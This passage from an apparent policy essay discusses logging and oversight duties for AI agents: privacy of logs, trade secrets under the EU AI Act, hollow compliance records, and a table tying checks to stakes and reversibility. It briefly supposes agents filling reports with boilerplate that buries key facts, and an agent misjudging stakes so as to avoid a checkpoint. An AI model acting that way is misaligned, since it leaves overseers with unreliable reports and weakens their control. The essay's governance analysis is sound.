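Requiring logs also creates a store of personal data and a way to watch employees. Only nine of the 63 documents clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance. Shi and DiFranzo propose keeping one record of each action, under one identifier, and giving each reader a different view of it. An engineer would see the tool calls, while the customer would see only the action that affected them, who authorised it and where to ask for a correction.

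Trade secrets are a weaker objection to logging than to publication, because Articles 12 and 26 of the EU AI Act require companies to keep logs but not to show them to competitors. Explanations conflict more with trade secrecy, since a rejected applicant may want to know exactly how the agent ranked people. Article 86 limits this conflict by requiring an explanation of only the main elements of the decision.

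Records written for compliance may be the most serious problem, because they take up readers' attention and contain little useful information. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Proper evidence would include the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

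Agents could make this problem worse, since a model can write formal-sounding text with very little time or compute. If a law required every agent to list its assumptions, many reports would probably include "I assumed that the data provided was accurate", and the sentence about the 60 customers would be harder to find. An inspector would have to compare a sample of records with the traces, as Yang and colleagues did with work reports, to see whether the records contained anything useful.

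The EU postponed its own rules partly because the standards weren't ready. A law that demanded faithful explanations from agents would be hard to enforce now, because there is no accepted test of whether an explanation is faithful. But companies can already record who approved an action, what the agent changed and whom an affected person can contact, without such a test. Requiring these records would probably add more than a general demand for longer logs, since many agents already keep traces.

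### Matching the duty to the stakes

Few people would want a full work record for every task. *Article 14* makes oversight depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Shi and DiFranzo would accept automated checks for minor, reversible actions and require more independent ones for consequential changes. A duty on these lines might look like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
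|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Sorting files into folders: trace | Sending a routine email: trace and a line in the report |
| High stakes | Drafting a shortlist of job applicants: trace, stated assumptions, and a human check before anyone uses the list | Paying salaries: approved plan, stated assumptions, independent check before payment, and a log nobody can alter |

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its area of use, whereas Singapore's triggers depend mostly on the individual action. The second approach suits general-purpose agents better, because the same agent may answer a question, sort files and make a payment within an hour. An agent that deletes a company's sales records could do great damage without belonging to any high-risk category. But a company can find out whether the AI Act covers recruitment before it buys a system, while a rule about actions requires someone to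 classify each tool and keep the list up to date.

The operator should make that classification, because an agent that misjudged the stakes could avoid a checkpoint. The operator also has to classify related actions as a group. One mistaken email is a nuisance, but if the operator classified each email separately, all 1,150 renewal notices would go through as low-stakes work.
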